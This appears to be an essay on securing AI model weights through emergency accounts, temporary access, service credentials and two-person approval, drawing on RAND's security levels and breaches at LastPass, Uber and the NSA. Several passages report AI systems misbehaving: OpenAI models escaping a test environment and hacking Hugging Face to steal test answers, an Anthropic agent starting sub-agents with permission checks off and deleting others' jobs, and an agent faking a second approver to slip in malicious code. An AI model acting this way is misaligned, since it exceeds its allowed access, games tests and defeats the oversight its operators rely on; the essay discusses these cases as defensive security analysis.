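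The second phase covers command-line tools and other programs engineers use to manage Azure. Microsoft first planned it for early 2025, moved it to October 2025, and let customers with complex systems postpone it until July 2026. Even after enforcement starts, a Global Administrator can ask Microsoft's support staff to lift it temporarily. The requirement applies to people's accounts but not to service accounts set up in the form Microsoft recommends for software.

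An emergency account can be exempt from a customer's own access policies and still need a passkey. The customer writes the Conditional Access policies and can exclude any account from them, but those exclusions don't affect Microsoft's multifactor authentication requirement. Microsoft's *Planning for mandatory multifactor authentication for Azure and other admin portals* says the requirement operates "on top of" the customer's policies.

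Suppose an administrator mistakenly writes a policy that admits only laptops with a security certificate that nobody has installed yet. Every ordinary administrator is now locked out. Two colleagues take the hardware key out of the safe and enter its PIN. The key and PIN together satisfy Microsoft's MFA requirement without a phone network or an outside identity provider. The emergency account is exempt from the faulty policy, so the colleagues can log in and correct it. The account still depends on Entra, so it would not help if Entra itself were down.

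Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, a guide for customers, still gives the older advice to exempt at least one account from MFA and store its random password in a secure place. A company that follows this advice may discover in a crisis that the exempt account can no longer sign in to the administration sites with only a password.

Microsoft's MFA requirement also leaves gaps in the protection of weights. In its second phase, it applies to creating, changing or deleting cloud resources, but not to reading them, and it covers only requests sent to Azure's management service. A program that copies a file from storage normally contacts the storage service instead, so an AI developer has to impose its own MFA rule on access to the weights, as SL2 requires. Microsoft also does not enforce the requirement in its separate cloud for the American government, so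 a developer that moved there for better isolation would also need its own MFA rule for administration.

Texted codes meet the requirement, at least for now. In September 2026 Microsoft made passkeys the default for users who rely on texts or phone calls, and it will stop providing those methods in 2027. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra ID authentication overhaul to start in September 2026* (2026) reported a single deadline of 1 February 2027, but by late September Microsoft (2026) was giving Global Administrators until 1 July. Customers can keep using texted codes after these dates if they pay an outside telecoms provider.

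For five months, the most powerful accounts in Entra can keep using a login method that Microsoft no longer considers secure for other staff. Microsoft may want to avoid locking out the administrators who would have to help everyone else, but a company with working emergency accounts has little need for that protection. Any company can end the exemption early by requiring its administrators to use passkeys now.

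### RAND's case for having no way back in

RAND's SL5 benchmark forbids any alternative access or retrieval system for the keys that protect the weights. If someone loses the password or security key, the data are lost forever, and nobody in the company can approve an exception. The benchmark also puts security well above availability, so staff may not breach a security policy even when the system is down. For example, they may not connect an outside device to an isolated network to diagnose a serious fault.

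RAND's concern about emergency access helps explain these rules. Any method of recovering a lost key also gives an attacker a way to obtain it. An attacker who cannot defeat the normal login can pretend to have lost a key, bribe the person who approves recoveries, or cause an outage and wait for staff to relax the rules. SL5 is meant to withstand the most capable states, which have the resources to try all of these. If no recovery method exists, attackers cannot deceive or bribe staff into using it.

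A company that lost its only usable copy of a model would have to pay to train it again, which could be very expensive, and accept longer outages. Experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would significantly harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some thought SL3 was already enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest ones.

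A company could reduce the risk of permanently losing the weights by keeping several copies, each protected by its own keys. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per year of becoming unusable because its keys are lost, and a 1% chance of being stolen. With two independent copies, the chance of losing both falls to 0.01%, but the chance that at least one is stolen rises to almost 2%. A third copy cuts the risk of total loss to 0.0001% and raises the risk of theft to about 3%. These percentages are invented, and real copies are never fully independent, since one fire or one faulty batch of devices could affect several. Still, a second copy seems worth having, while a third adds about as much risk of theft as the second and removes very little risk of loss.

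A company can follow both Microsoft's advice and RAND's rule if it keeps its login system separate from the system that holds the keys to the weights. Microsoft's advice is meant to let a customer regain control of its login system, while RAND's rule allows no recovery route for the keys. If someone using the emergency Global Administrator account can reset the login of a researcher who has access to the weights, that account is itself a recovery route, and SL5 would rule it out.

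### An outage at an AI company

In an emergency, engineers may need access to a system that the emergency itself has blocked, as happened in OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024. Willison (2024) records that almost all of OpenAI's services were down for four hours after it installed a new monitoring program. The program caused thousands of servers to send demanding requests to Kubernetes, the software that manages them. These requests overwhelmed Kubernetes's control plane, the part that takes engineers' commands. OpenAI explained, in a passage quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024), that its engineers needed the control plane to remove the program but could not reach it because of the overload.

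An emergency account alone would not have solved this, because the engineers' problem was reaching the system, not proving who they were. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no guaranteed way into the control plane under such a load and promised to build one. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, set out to remove similar circular dependencies after two outages in late 2025. It secures its systems with its own access products, so if those products failed, engineers could lose access to the tools they need to repair them. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Code Orange* (2026), Cloudflare has since set up emergency routes for 18 key services, and its staff have practised using them.

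Suppose the same fault occurs at an AI company that has an emergency route into its control plane. An engineer must stop the monitoring program, restore the last working configuration and restart the servers that run the model. The servers load the weights automatically when they start, so the engineer needs permission to restart them but not to open or copy the weights.

An ordinary Kubernetes administrator account would give the engineer much more than that. Its holder can usually start a new program with the same storage access as the one that serves the model, and use it to copy the weights elsewhere, even if the account has been removed from the weights' access list. The company has to limit a restore-only account to particular actions, such as stopping programs, restarting machines and returning to configurations it has already approved. The account should not be able to start new programs,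 change permissions or retrieve encryption keys.

Outages are unpredictable, so a fixed list of emergency actions may leave out the one that would end the next outage. The company could keep a second emergency account with wider powers, including the ability to install a repair before the usual code review, and require more people to open it. This would slow the response to unusual faults, but most companies that run a chat service can recover from an extra hour of downtime more easily than from the theft of a model.

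Other faults involve the weights more directly. If a disk damages the stored files, engineers can replace them with another encrypted copy, and software can check the copy by comparing its hash, a short value calculated from the whole file, with the one on record. Nobody needs to read the decrypted weights to do this. If the system that supplies encryption keys to the servers stops working, whoever repairs it needs permission to restart it but not to export the keys.

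If the keys are lost, restarting machines will not help. A company that follows the SL5 rule has to use another copy of the weights or train the model again. A company working at a lower security level may decide that it cannot afford this and keep a recovery key. It should then split that key between people at different sites, so that no one can use it alone, and keep it separate from the emergency account that engineers use to restart servers.

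## Permanent and temporary administrator rights for people and software

An engineer with standing access holds a right even when they are not using it. A colleague without that right has to request it, give a reason and wait for approval. The engineer skips these steps, so standing access is an exemption from the request procedure, even if the company has never thought of it as one.

Anyone who takes over an engineer's session can use the engineer's administrator rights without giving a reason, just as the engineer could. If someone uses malicious software to steal the engineer's login token, they can use every right the engineer holds, including some the engineer last needed a year ago.

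Standing access makes sense for routine tasks such as reading one's own email, where filing a request each time would be a nuisance. It is hard to justify for a right that could do great harm and is seldom used. Suppose an engineer spends two hours a week changing permissions on the storage that holds the weights. With standing access, the engineer also has that right for the other 166 hours. Across ten such engineers, the right is available to an intruder for 1,680 account-hours a week, although the company needs it for only 20.

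### Indirect access to the weights

An administrator who is barred from reading the weights but controls the access list can add their own name, copy the file and then remove the name. Afterwards, only the logs show that the list was changed.

People can also gain access to the weights through software. The program that runs the model has to read the weights, so anyone who can change that program can make it send a copy somewhere else. The access list would look the same after the change, with the program as the only reader. Engineers who maintain the tools that build and install the program can also make this change, although they may never have thought of themselves as having access to the weights.

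A company can find these people by starting with everyone who can read the weights, then adding everyone who can change the access list, change the software that reads the weights, or reset the login of anyone already counted. It repeats the search for each person added until it finds no one new. In an invented example, 5 researchers can read the weights, 8 administrators control the storage, 30 engineers can change the software that runs the model, and 6 people run the login system. If no one appears twice, 49 people can reach the weights.

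The difference is large under the formula Nevo used to argue for keeping the number of people small. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one person leaks them is about 10% for 5 people and about 63% for 49. The risk would fall if a second person had to approve every change to the code, because the 30 engineers could no longer act alone.

RAND's SL3 rules for sensitive interactions also cover editing the code of the system through which people use the weights, so a company that applies the rules only to people on the access list has misread them.

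### How temporary access works

With temporary access, the company first decides who may request which rights. Being allowed to request a right does not give an engineer access. When a job comes up, the engineer requests a specific right on a specific system, such as permission to change storage settings in one data centre. The request includes a reason, usually the number of a fault report or planned task, so that a reviewer can later compare what the engineer did with what the job required.

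The system then requires the engineer to use a security key again, because otherwise someone who had stolen a session could make the request. A second person approves requests for the most powerful rights. The engineer receives the right until a set time, when the system automatically removes it.

Automatic removal of temporary administrator rights follows Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for refusing access by default. If a temporary right ends too early, the person who needs it asks for it back, whereas a forgotten permanent right can last for years.

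Removal can fail in less obvious ways. If a server accepts any token issued before the right ended, the engineer may be able to keep using the right until the token expires, perhaps an hour later. The company should make tokens expire when the right does, or end the session at that point.

A more serious problem is that an administrator can create lasting access during a temporary session. Two hours is enough time to add an account, issue a new key or schedule a nightly program, all of which remain after the right expires. The intruders in the Microsoft breach did something similar when they created new applications and gave them access to mailboxes. A company can compare permissions before and after each session, or exclude the power to create new access from most temporary rights.

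Temporary access is a much better defence against an attacker who has brief access than against one who can wait. Suppose an engineer holds administrator rights for one two-hour period each week, and an attacker controls the engineer's session for one hour at a random time. The chance that the two periods overlap is 3 in 168, or just under 2%. But malicious software that stays on the engineer's laptop for a week is certain to be there when the engineer next receives the rights.

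A time limit on administrator rights does little to restrict copying while the rights are active. At 10 gigabits a second, someone could copy 9 terabytes in two hours, which is more than enough for many models. Stopping an engineer from copying the weights during an approved session requires a limit on how much data they can transfer.

Engineers have good reasons to dislike requesting temporary administrator rights. Someone repairing a fault at three in the morning may have to wake an approver, and each minute of delay lengthens the outage. These delays tempt companies to approve every request automatically or to grant rights for very long periods. An engineer who renews an eight-hour right every morning still has standing access during working hours.

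A reasonable compromise is to require stricter procedures for riskier rights. The engineer on call could immediately get permission to restart servers by giving a reason and touching a security key. A right that could expose the weights would need approval, even at night.

Some permanent access will remain. An emergency account needs permanent rights because the system for requesting temporary ones may have failed. That system's administrators also have permanent power in effect, since they can change its rules and give themselves any right it controls. Temporary access can reduce the number of people with permanent power from dozens to a few, and the company can then put more effort into protecting those few accounts.

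### RAND's rule and OpenAI's changes

For sensitive interactions, RAND's SL3 benchmark requires that "No one has persistent access", with no exception for executives or security staff. At SL2, the security team must track permissions and frequently remove unnecessary ones, but an engineer may keep a permission for as long as the job requires it.

RAND gave two examples of what it meant. One is that people should view code through a website instead of keeping copies on their own machines, since a copy remains after the permission has ended. The same is true of copied weights. The other is that permissions should need periodic renewal. RAND set no interval, so a company that renews them every three months could claim to follow the rule, even though an attacker could use a stolen session on any day in between. A right that lasts only as long as a particular task comes much closer to the rule's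 apparent purpose.

OpenAI reduced standing access after its own models broke into another company. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that the models escaped a controlled testing environment to steal the answers to a test OpenAI was giving them. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions there. OpenAI disclosed its models' role in July 2026.

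OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges", removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and put stronger barriers around programs that run code written by models. It designed its new network controls so that taking over one program does not give an intruder access to the internet or to other internal networks.

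OpenAI did not say whether the privileges had belonged to staff, programs or both, or how many remained. The statement is evidence that a leading developer considered its earlier standing privileges excessive, but it does not show whether OpenAI meets RAND's rule.

OpenAI reported that the security work as a whole came at great cost and delayed its research. In mid-August, a significant number of tasks involving Astra, an unreleased model, were still on hold until engineers could move them to the stricter environment. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had announced tighter limits on network and tool access for the company's more capable models, along with stronger encryption and protection of their weights, because the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework.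 Much of the cost presumably came from changing an environment that hundreds of projects already depended on, which is a reason to restrict standing access before a research department comes to depend on it.

### Separate accounts and devices for administration

Even a temporary administrator right is only as safe as the device the engineer uses it on. Engineers open email attachments and web pages from strangers on their ordinary work laptops. If an engineer also administers the storage system from the same laptop, malicious software that arrives by email can wait for the administrator session and take it over.

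Many companies give administrators a second account, with no mailbox, for privileged work. An administrator reads email with the ordinary account and switches to the privileged one to change permissions. This limits what a thief gains from the ordinary account's password, but it doesn't help much if the administrator uses both accounts on one infected laptop, since software that records typing will collect both passwords. A separate device used only for administration, which cannot open email or most websites, removes that weakness.

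An administrator should also avoid using a powerful account on a poorly protected machine, because attackers who break into that machine can steal the login details and use them on better-protected ones. RAND cites the hacking of the Sands casino company, in which attackers broke into a weakly protected test server, found a senior systems engineer's login details there, and used them to compromise the rest of the network.

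RAND's requirements become stricter with each security level (SL). SL2 bans the use of work devices for personal activities. SL3 also bans less secure applications from machines that hold weights or encryption keys. SL4 calls for specially secured access hardware and devices with very limited functions, such as Chromebooks. A second device is a nuisance to carry and maintain, but few people should need one to access weights, and the cost per person is trivial compared with the cost of training a model.

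### The LastPass breach of 2022

LastPass sells software that keeps customers' passwords in encrypted vaults, and its own engineers used the product to store the company's keys. Toubba (2023), the chief executive, described two connected break-ins in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions*. According to the company, the intruder first compromised a software engineer's work laptop and stole source code and internal secrets, then used this information to choose targets for the second attack.

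The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, which fined LastPass's British company £1.2 million, gives the most detailed description of the break-ins. It found that in the first one, the intruder relied on a login that the developer had already completed, including multi-factor authentication (MFA). The MFA had worked, but it protected only the start of the session.

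LastPass kept backups of its customer database in Amazon's cloud. Opening them required an Amazon access key and an encryption key, which was also encrypted. The intruder had found the encrypted version in the stolen source code. The key to decrypt it was in the work vaults of four senior engineers.

The intruder targeted one of the four engineers at home. LastPass's statement, quoted by Security Affairs, said that the attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on the engineer's home computer and installed software that recorded the engineer's master password. According to the ICO, the engineer had linked a personal LastPass account to the work account, so the same master password opened both. The intruder also copied a cookie that the engineer had obtained by logging in properly. The cookie marked the device as trusted, which exempted the intruder from LastPass's request for a second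 factor.

LastPass responded to the first break-in by replacing its Amazon access keys between 16 and 18 August 2022. On 20 August the intruder exported the contents of the engineer's vault, which gave access to the backups despite the new keys. The intruder continued copying data until 22 September, including personal data on about 1.6 million British customers. TechFinitive's *LastPass Hack* quotes the company as saying that investigators initially had difficulty telling the intruder's activity from the engineer's because the login details were valid.

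Only four people at LastPass held the key, which is very few by most companies' standards and well within the "low tens" that some of RAND's experts wanted for access to weights. The small number did not protect LastPass, because the intruder could find out who the four were and needed only one of them. Each was a valuable target because they held the key all the time, in a vault they could open from a home computer.

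An engineer needs to decrypt a backup only when restoring or testing it. LastPass could have kept the decryption key in a separate service that used it for approved restores without revealing it to anyone. The engineer's vault would then have contained nothing that could decrypt the backups. An intruder might still have requested a restore in the engineer's name, but a reviewer could have checked whether anyone had planned one.

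The passwords inside LastPass customers' vaults stayed encrypted because only the customers had the master passwords. No LastPass administrator could read the vault passwords, so the intruder could not get them by stealing an administrator's access, but could still try to guess weak master passwords. An AI developer cannot copy this design completely, because its own servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

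Toubba reported that LastPass changed its controls on privileged access after the breach. The ICO's findings suggest that changing habits took longer. In May 2023, LastPass prohibited staff from linking personal and work accounts. It did not finish giving all employees company-owned mobile devices until the end of 2024, more than two years after the break-in. Its policy now prohibits using personal devices for work unless the company explicitly approves it. Exemptions can therefore return, so the policy's strength depends on who can approve them and how often they do.

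### Service accounts and stored credentials

Microsoft's mandatory MFA exempts workload identities, the company's term for accounts that belong to software, because a program cannot touch a security key. This exemption is unavoidable, but it means service accounts need other protection.

Programs have traditionally proved their identity with a stored password or key. Anyone who copies it can use it in the program's place, often from another computer, until someone changes it. Programmers regularly expose these secrets by accident. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes submitted to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, contained an unprotected secret. RAND also mentions dozens of administrator keys for Amazon's cloud that companies and universities accidentally published inside software packages.

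*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes how, in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave access to models including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. It worked for about two weeks because nothing made it expire sooner. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not reach any weights.

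A stored administrator password made the 2022 Uber breach much worse. The attacker had already got past Uber's authentication app by deceiving a user. In messages that security researchers published at the time, the attacker claimed to have then found a script on an internal file share that contained an administrator's login for Uber's credential store, which holds the passwords and keys for the company's other systems. The attacker claimed that the store gave access to Uber's cloud, email and login services. Uber was less specific, saying that the attacker had reached other employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions on several tools.

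If the attacker's description is accurate, Uber had bought a password-storage product of the sort security advisers recommend, then left the password to it in a plain-text script. The script probably needed only one or two of the stored passwords, but its account could retrieve all of them at any hour without a second factor, so anyone who found the file could do the same.

### What can replace a second factor for software

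Short-lived credentials limit the damage from leaked secrets. When a program starts, its cloud platform signs a statement identifying it. The program presents this statement to a credential service, which checks the signature and issues a token that lasts for, say, an hour. The program obtains a new token before the old one expires. The code doesn't need to contain a password, and a token that someone accidentally publishes works for an hour at most.

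A short token lifetime helps much less against an intruder who controls the machine, since they can obtain new tokens the same way the program does. Even a single stolen token may be enough, because an intruder could copy 4.5 terabytes in an hour at 10 gigabits a second. The company could shorten the lifetime to five minutes, but a brief failure of the credential service would then stop the programs that depend on it.

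A company can also narrow what each account may do. The server that answers customers' questions needs to load one encrypted copy of one model, but it doesn't need to read other models, alter the files or give other accounts access. A training program has to save its progress to one location, and a program that monitors temperature in the data centre needs no access to weights. Programs are easier to restrict this way than people, because a program usually does the same few things every day and an engineer can list them.

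Engineers often give a new program broad rights because they want it to work and don't yet know exactly what it needs. They mean to narrow the rights later, but move on to something else. The old test application in the Microsoft breach may have acquired its access this way. Because a program has no departure date, as an employee does, it can keep its rights for years after it is abandoned. RAND's SL2 benchmark has the security team track the access of services and processes as well as people, and remove what they no longer need. It would also help if each service account had a named owner, and if the account stopped working when the owner left and nobody took it over.

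The third protection is a source restriction, which makes the system accept a credential only from particular machines or networks. If someone copies a key from a leaked script and tries it from home, it fails. The restriction is easier to maintain for software than for an emergency account, because servers seldom move and engineers can update the rule when they install new ones. It does not stop an intruder who is already on an approved machine.

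Anthropic uses several of these measures. According to ai.rud.is, the ten controls for protecting weights listed in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report include hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, approval of individual devices, and network rules that reject privileged operations from unapproved locations. RAND's SL2 example for people handling weights has a one-minute interval, so a token stolen just after a check would remain useful for much longer under the hourly rule. But the two measures may not cover the same accounts, and Anthropic could also require a fresh check for particular actions. The public version of the report omits caveats on six of the ten controls and doesn't identify which six, so readers cannot know whether the hourly rule has exceptions.

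These protections work best together. Suppose a stolen credential lasts an hour, can read only one model's encrypted file and works only from the servers that run that model. The thief must already be inside one of those servers to use it, and must still find a way to decrypt the file and move it out. A permanent administrator key that works from anywhere would be enough on its own to steal the model.

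### AI agents with a staff member's rights

An AI agent is software that chooses its own steps, so an engineer cannot list in advance what it will do. The easiest way to set one up is to run it on the engineer's computer with the engineer's saved logins. The agent then has all the engineer's standing access, including rights unrelated to its task.

ai.rud.is summarises an incident from section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's risk report, in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a group of linked computers) that held very sensitive resources. The task itself involved starting more agents, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Because of old instructions that nobody had revised, the main agent started these sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs running on the cluster, which was how Anthropic discovered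 the agents.

Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The explanation is plausible because deleting finished or failed jobs is a normal part of such work. For setting permissions, the agent's intention matters less than its ability to delete so much, since an agent can manage its own jobs without the right to delete anyone else's.

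A tired engineer could have made the same mistake with the same rights. The problem is worse with the agent because it can issue many commands before anyone looks, and it can start other agents that do the same. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security managers, compares an agent that departs from its user's intentions to an insider attack. It cites a 2026 report by the research firm Ponemon Institute, which found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. A company that lets an agent use a senior engineer's account should not take days to decide whether something has gone wrong.

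The option to turn off the permission checks had a purpose. An agent that asks for approval before every command is of little use for a task that runs all night, and a person who has approved 200 harmless commands will probably approve the next one without reading it. Anthropic has since added controls that it believes would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from running without checks, but the engineer still has reason to want fewer interruptions. Giving the agent a narrow account meets that need better, because the agent can work for hours without asking as long as it can't reach anything valuable or hard to replace.

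The first step in limiting an agent's account is to give the agent its own identity. If the agent uses an engineer's login, the records attribute its actions to the engineer. With a separate identity, the company can see which of them deleted a file, and it can suspend the agent without locking out the engineer.

An agent working for an engineer should receive only the rights that the engineer has and the task needs. Suppose an engineer may delete any job on a cluster, change storage permissions and read test results, and asks an agent to run 50 tests and summarise them. The agent needs to start jobs, stop the ones it started and read their results. It doesn't need to delete other people's jobs or change storage permissions. Any sub-agent should get the same rights as the agent or fewer, and both should lose those rights when the task ends.

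The computer system has to enforce these limits. An instruction to delete only its own jobs works only if the agent understands it and correctly recognises which jobs are its own. If the cluster records who started each job and stops agents from deleting jobs they didn't start, a confused agent gets an error message and the jobs continue. OpenAI's experience with Hugging Face shows that this may not be enough for a model with strong hacking skills, since OpenAI's models gained access that nobody had given them. For such a model, the company also has to reduce the number of services the agent can contact, because each may have a flaw the agent could exploit.

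Agents that write software can also have indirect access to the weights. An agent may have no right to open the weights but still be able to edit and install the program that reads them. The company should treat that agent as having access to the weights, as it would an engineer with the same rights. It can still let the agent propose changes to the program, but allow only an account that the agent cannot use to install them.

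## Approval by a second person

An engineer who has logged in properly and obtained temporary access can still misuse it, and so can an intruder who controls that engineer's laptop. Two-party control requires a second authorised person to approve each sensitive action, so that one person or one stolen account is not enough to take the weights. If the approval system has a command that exempts senior engineers from this rule, attackers have more reason to steal those engineers' accounts.

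### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how its staff get access to model weights. An employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a justification. A second person must authorise the access at the time of the request, not in advance. The permission then expires automatically.

In July 2023, Anthropic wrote that nobody should have persistent access to critical systems, and that staff should instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. It said large technology companies already worked this way, and that AI labs without their resources could too.

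According to Anthropic, the control makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights. It also gives the security team less to monitor, because people have access only during approved periods.

An engineer can still copy the weights during an approved session, because the person who approves the request does not necessarily supervise the work. Anthropic did not specify in the 2025 report who may act as the second person, or whether that person sees anything the engineer does after approval.

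Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a broader control. A second employee must now approve requests for the weights "and other sensitive resources". This could cover some of the indirect routes to the weights, such as the login system, but Anthropic did not list the resources. It also removed part of a footnote to this control for public safety reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the footnote contained an exemption. Anthropic's August 2026 report still included two-party approval for access to weights, according to ai.rud.is.

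Anthropic also tightened its code review in 2025. In the repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, some changes need additional reviews, and programmers must sign every change cryptographically. Anthropic uses its model Claude to help review routine changes and to speed up the re-review of minor updates to already approved changes. These re-reviews need care, because an attacker could get a harmless version approved and then add harmful lines as a minor update.

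### RAND's stricter rules

At SL3, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass this approval. It names three kinds of bypass: a "force submit" feature, direct access to the files outside the usual tools, and flaws in the review system. If a senior engineer can override reviews in emergencies, an intruder who takes over that engineer's account can install a program that sends out the weights without a colleague reviewing it first. Without the override, the intruder needs a second account or a reviewer who misses the harmful code.

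This rule is also useful for AI agents, because a system that blocks a command for everyone blocks it for agents too. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely took security-sensitive actions, such as trying to force changes into the main copy of a code repository. The rule is probably hard to meet in full, since in 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

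SL3 has a separate rule for making a full copy of the weights, for example to set up a new data centre. Several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each instance. They approve a fixed number of copies, which must stay within the access control system. At most 20 people may have the ability to make copies.

Requiring an executive to approve each new full copy of the weights stops an engineer who has permission to set up one copy from quietly making another on a less protected server. It also makes it harder for two friends on the same team to approve each other's copies. Companies rarely need a new full copy, so asking an executive each time should add little work. The other approvers still have to be willing to refuse after the executive has agreed.

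At SL4, a change to the code through which people use the weights can take effect no sooner than 24 hours after someone proposes it. RAND included this delay because an intruder who controls several employees' devices could otherwise propose a malicious change from one and approve it from another overnight, while their owners are asleep. The delay gives other people time to see the change and block it. But a change proposed on Friday evening could take effect on Saturday evening before anyone has looked, so the company should count only working hours or make sure that somebody reads proposals at weekends.

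SL4 also sets a stricter rule for the place where the weights are stored. Neither one person nor two people together can enter without further approval or validation, so two employees who conspire still have to get past someone else.

SL5 forbids anyone, including authorised staff, to interact with the system alone. If a second person only approves the request, someone with permission to do ordinary maintenance could still attach a device or replace a cable while alone in the room. A trusted colleague who is present can see this happen if they understand the work and pay attention.

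### The NSA's rule after Snowden

The US National Security Agency (NSA) adopted a two-person rule after Edward Snowden, one of its system administrators and an employee of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, leaked secret documents in June 2013. According to Packet Storm, Snowden took about 1.5 million files over roughly nine months. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress on 18 June that about 1,000 system administrators, most of them contractors, had Snowden's level of access in certain areas, according to The Washington Times (2013).

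Alexander told the same committee that the NSA was considering a requirement for two people to be present before anyone opened highly sensitive data, even for system administration. Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reports that the two were to have comparable authority and experience. This condition is sensible because a junior colleague might not recognise a suspicious command or dare to question it.

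Days later, Alexander announced the rule in a television interview. A press report quoted in Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) said the rule would require a second check on each attempt to access sensitive information, and that some intelligence agencies already had such a rule. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013) reported that by July the NSA had developed a version that required two administrators to work at the same time.

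Schneier on Security's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes a description of the NSA's rule that an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. The agency had also locked the server rooms that held such data and required a team of two to enter them. Alexander warned that the change would take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix.

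Three years later, the NSA had still not fully implemented the rule. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Should Take Additional Steps* (2016) examined seven of the 40 measures the agency had planned after the leaks. One was two-person access control over data centres and machine rooms, according to SC Magazine. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) lists it among the four measures the agency had fully or partly implemented.

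The auditors found that the NSA had no guidance on managing keys and did not consistently secure the server racks in those rooms. If a rack is unlocked, one member of a two-person team can reach its machines while the other is elsewhere in the room. The agency also had not finished introducing a second login factor for its high-level administrators, according to Government Executive (2017).

The NSA cut the number of system administrators, according to FCW, but Federal Times reports that it failed to reduce the number of privileged users. An organisation can have fewer administrators and still have as many privileged accounts.

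The inspector general concluded that the NSA's measures had not fully met their aim of reducing insider risk. The public record is a heavily redacted audit of what the NSA had put in place, so it is poor evidence of whether the two-person rule stopped any leaks. It does suggest that the rule is hard to introduce across a large organisation, even after a scandal. An AI developer should find this easier if it keeps its weights in a few places, as SL3 requires.

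### How much a second approver reduces the risk

Suppose that each person with access to the weights independently has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised, meaning that an intruder takes over their account or they decide to steal the weights. With 100 people, the chance that at least one is compromised in a given year is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If anyone with access can act alone, this is the yearly risk of theft.

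With two-party control, a thief needs two compromised people. The chance that exactly one of the 100 is compromised is 100 × 0.001 × 0.999^99, or about 9.06%. Subtracting this from the 9.52% chance that at least one is compromised leaves about 0.46%, the chance that at least two are.

This calculation assumes that an honest approver always catches a thief. Suppose instead that approvers consent to one request in five without checking it, and that a lone thief makes one request. The risk for 100 people is then 0.46% plus a fifth of 9.06%, or about 2.3%. The table gives the results for RAND's three SL3 limits: 100 people who may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 who may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 who may copy them.

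| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised | Theft possible if approvers fail to check one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% | 0.41% |

With careful approvers, the rule cuts the risk about 20-fold in a group of 100 people and about 100-fold in a group of 20. It helps the smaller group more because that group has only 190 possible pairs of thieves, compared with 4,950 in the larger one.

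Careless approval removes much of this benefit. In the group of 20, it accounts for about 95% of the remaining risk. Halving the rate of careless approvals would reduce the risk from 0.41% to about 0.21%, roughly the same reduction as halving the number of people with access.

The results also depend on what happens after a refusal. A thief who can try five times has a 67% chance of reaching a careless approver, which raises the risk for 100 people to about 6.6%. A company should therefore treat a refused request as a possible attack and have someone phone the person who supposedly made it. The approval system should also assign the approver, because a thief who can choose will ask whoever approves most readily.

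The 0.1% figure is invented and much lower than the 2% that Nevo used as an illustration. At 2%, a second approver reduces the risk for 50 people from 64% to about 26%. Two-party control works best when each person is already very unlikely to be compromised, so it cannot replace vetting or secure devices.

### When two approvals are not independent

The model overstates the risk in one respect, because two unrelated thieves in the same company may never find each other. But several things can make a second compromise much more likely once the first has happened.

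Engineers at the same company usually have similar laptops managed by the same software. An attacker who takes over that software could control both the requester's and the approver's devices. If such a takeover has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance that two people in a group of 20 are compromised rises from 0.02% to about 0.12%. Giving the approver a separate device that the ordinary management software cannot control would reduce this risk.

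An intruder can also use the first victim to reach the second. Someone who controls an engineer's email and chat accounts can see who normally approves the engineer's requests and write to that person in the engineer's usual style. If this works one time in ten, the risk for the group of 20 is about 0.2%, ten times what it would be if the two people were compromised independently.

An approval system may also count two accounts as two people when one person or agent controls both. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, described by ai.rud.is, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved by someone else. A company can prevent this among its staff by issuing each person one approver's key and checking their identity in person.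 It should also not count an agent and the engineer it works for as two approvers.

Approval by a second person can also fail when both people have the same manager, who could tell one engineer to copy the weights and another to approve the request. Both might obey. SL3 partly addresses this by requiring security staff, who normally have a different manager, to review sensitive actions before they take effect. A chief executive is still above both groups, so the security team also needs the authority to refuse. RAND includes this authority at SL4.

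Two people can also conspire to get round the rule, as the Daily Dot pointed out about the NSA's version. RAND's discussion of how spies recruit employees suggests that this may be easier than it sounds. A recruiter can hide that they work for a foreign state and invent a cause that suits the employee, such as making the company more transparent or slowing down AI. Two colleagues who believe in such a cause might both agree to help, and might find it easier to do so together.

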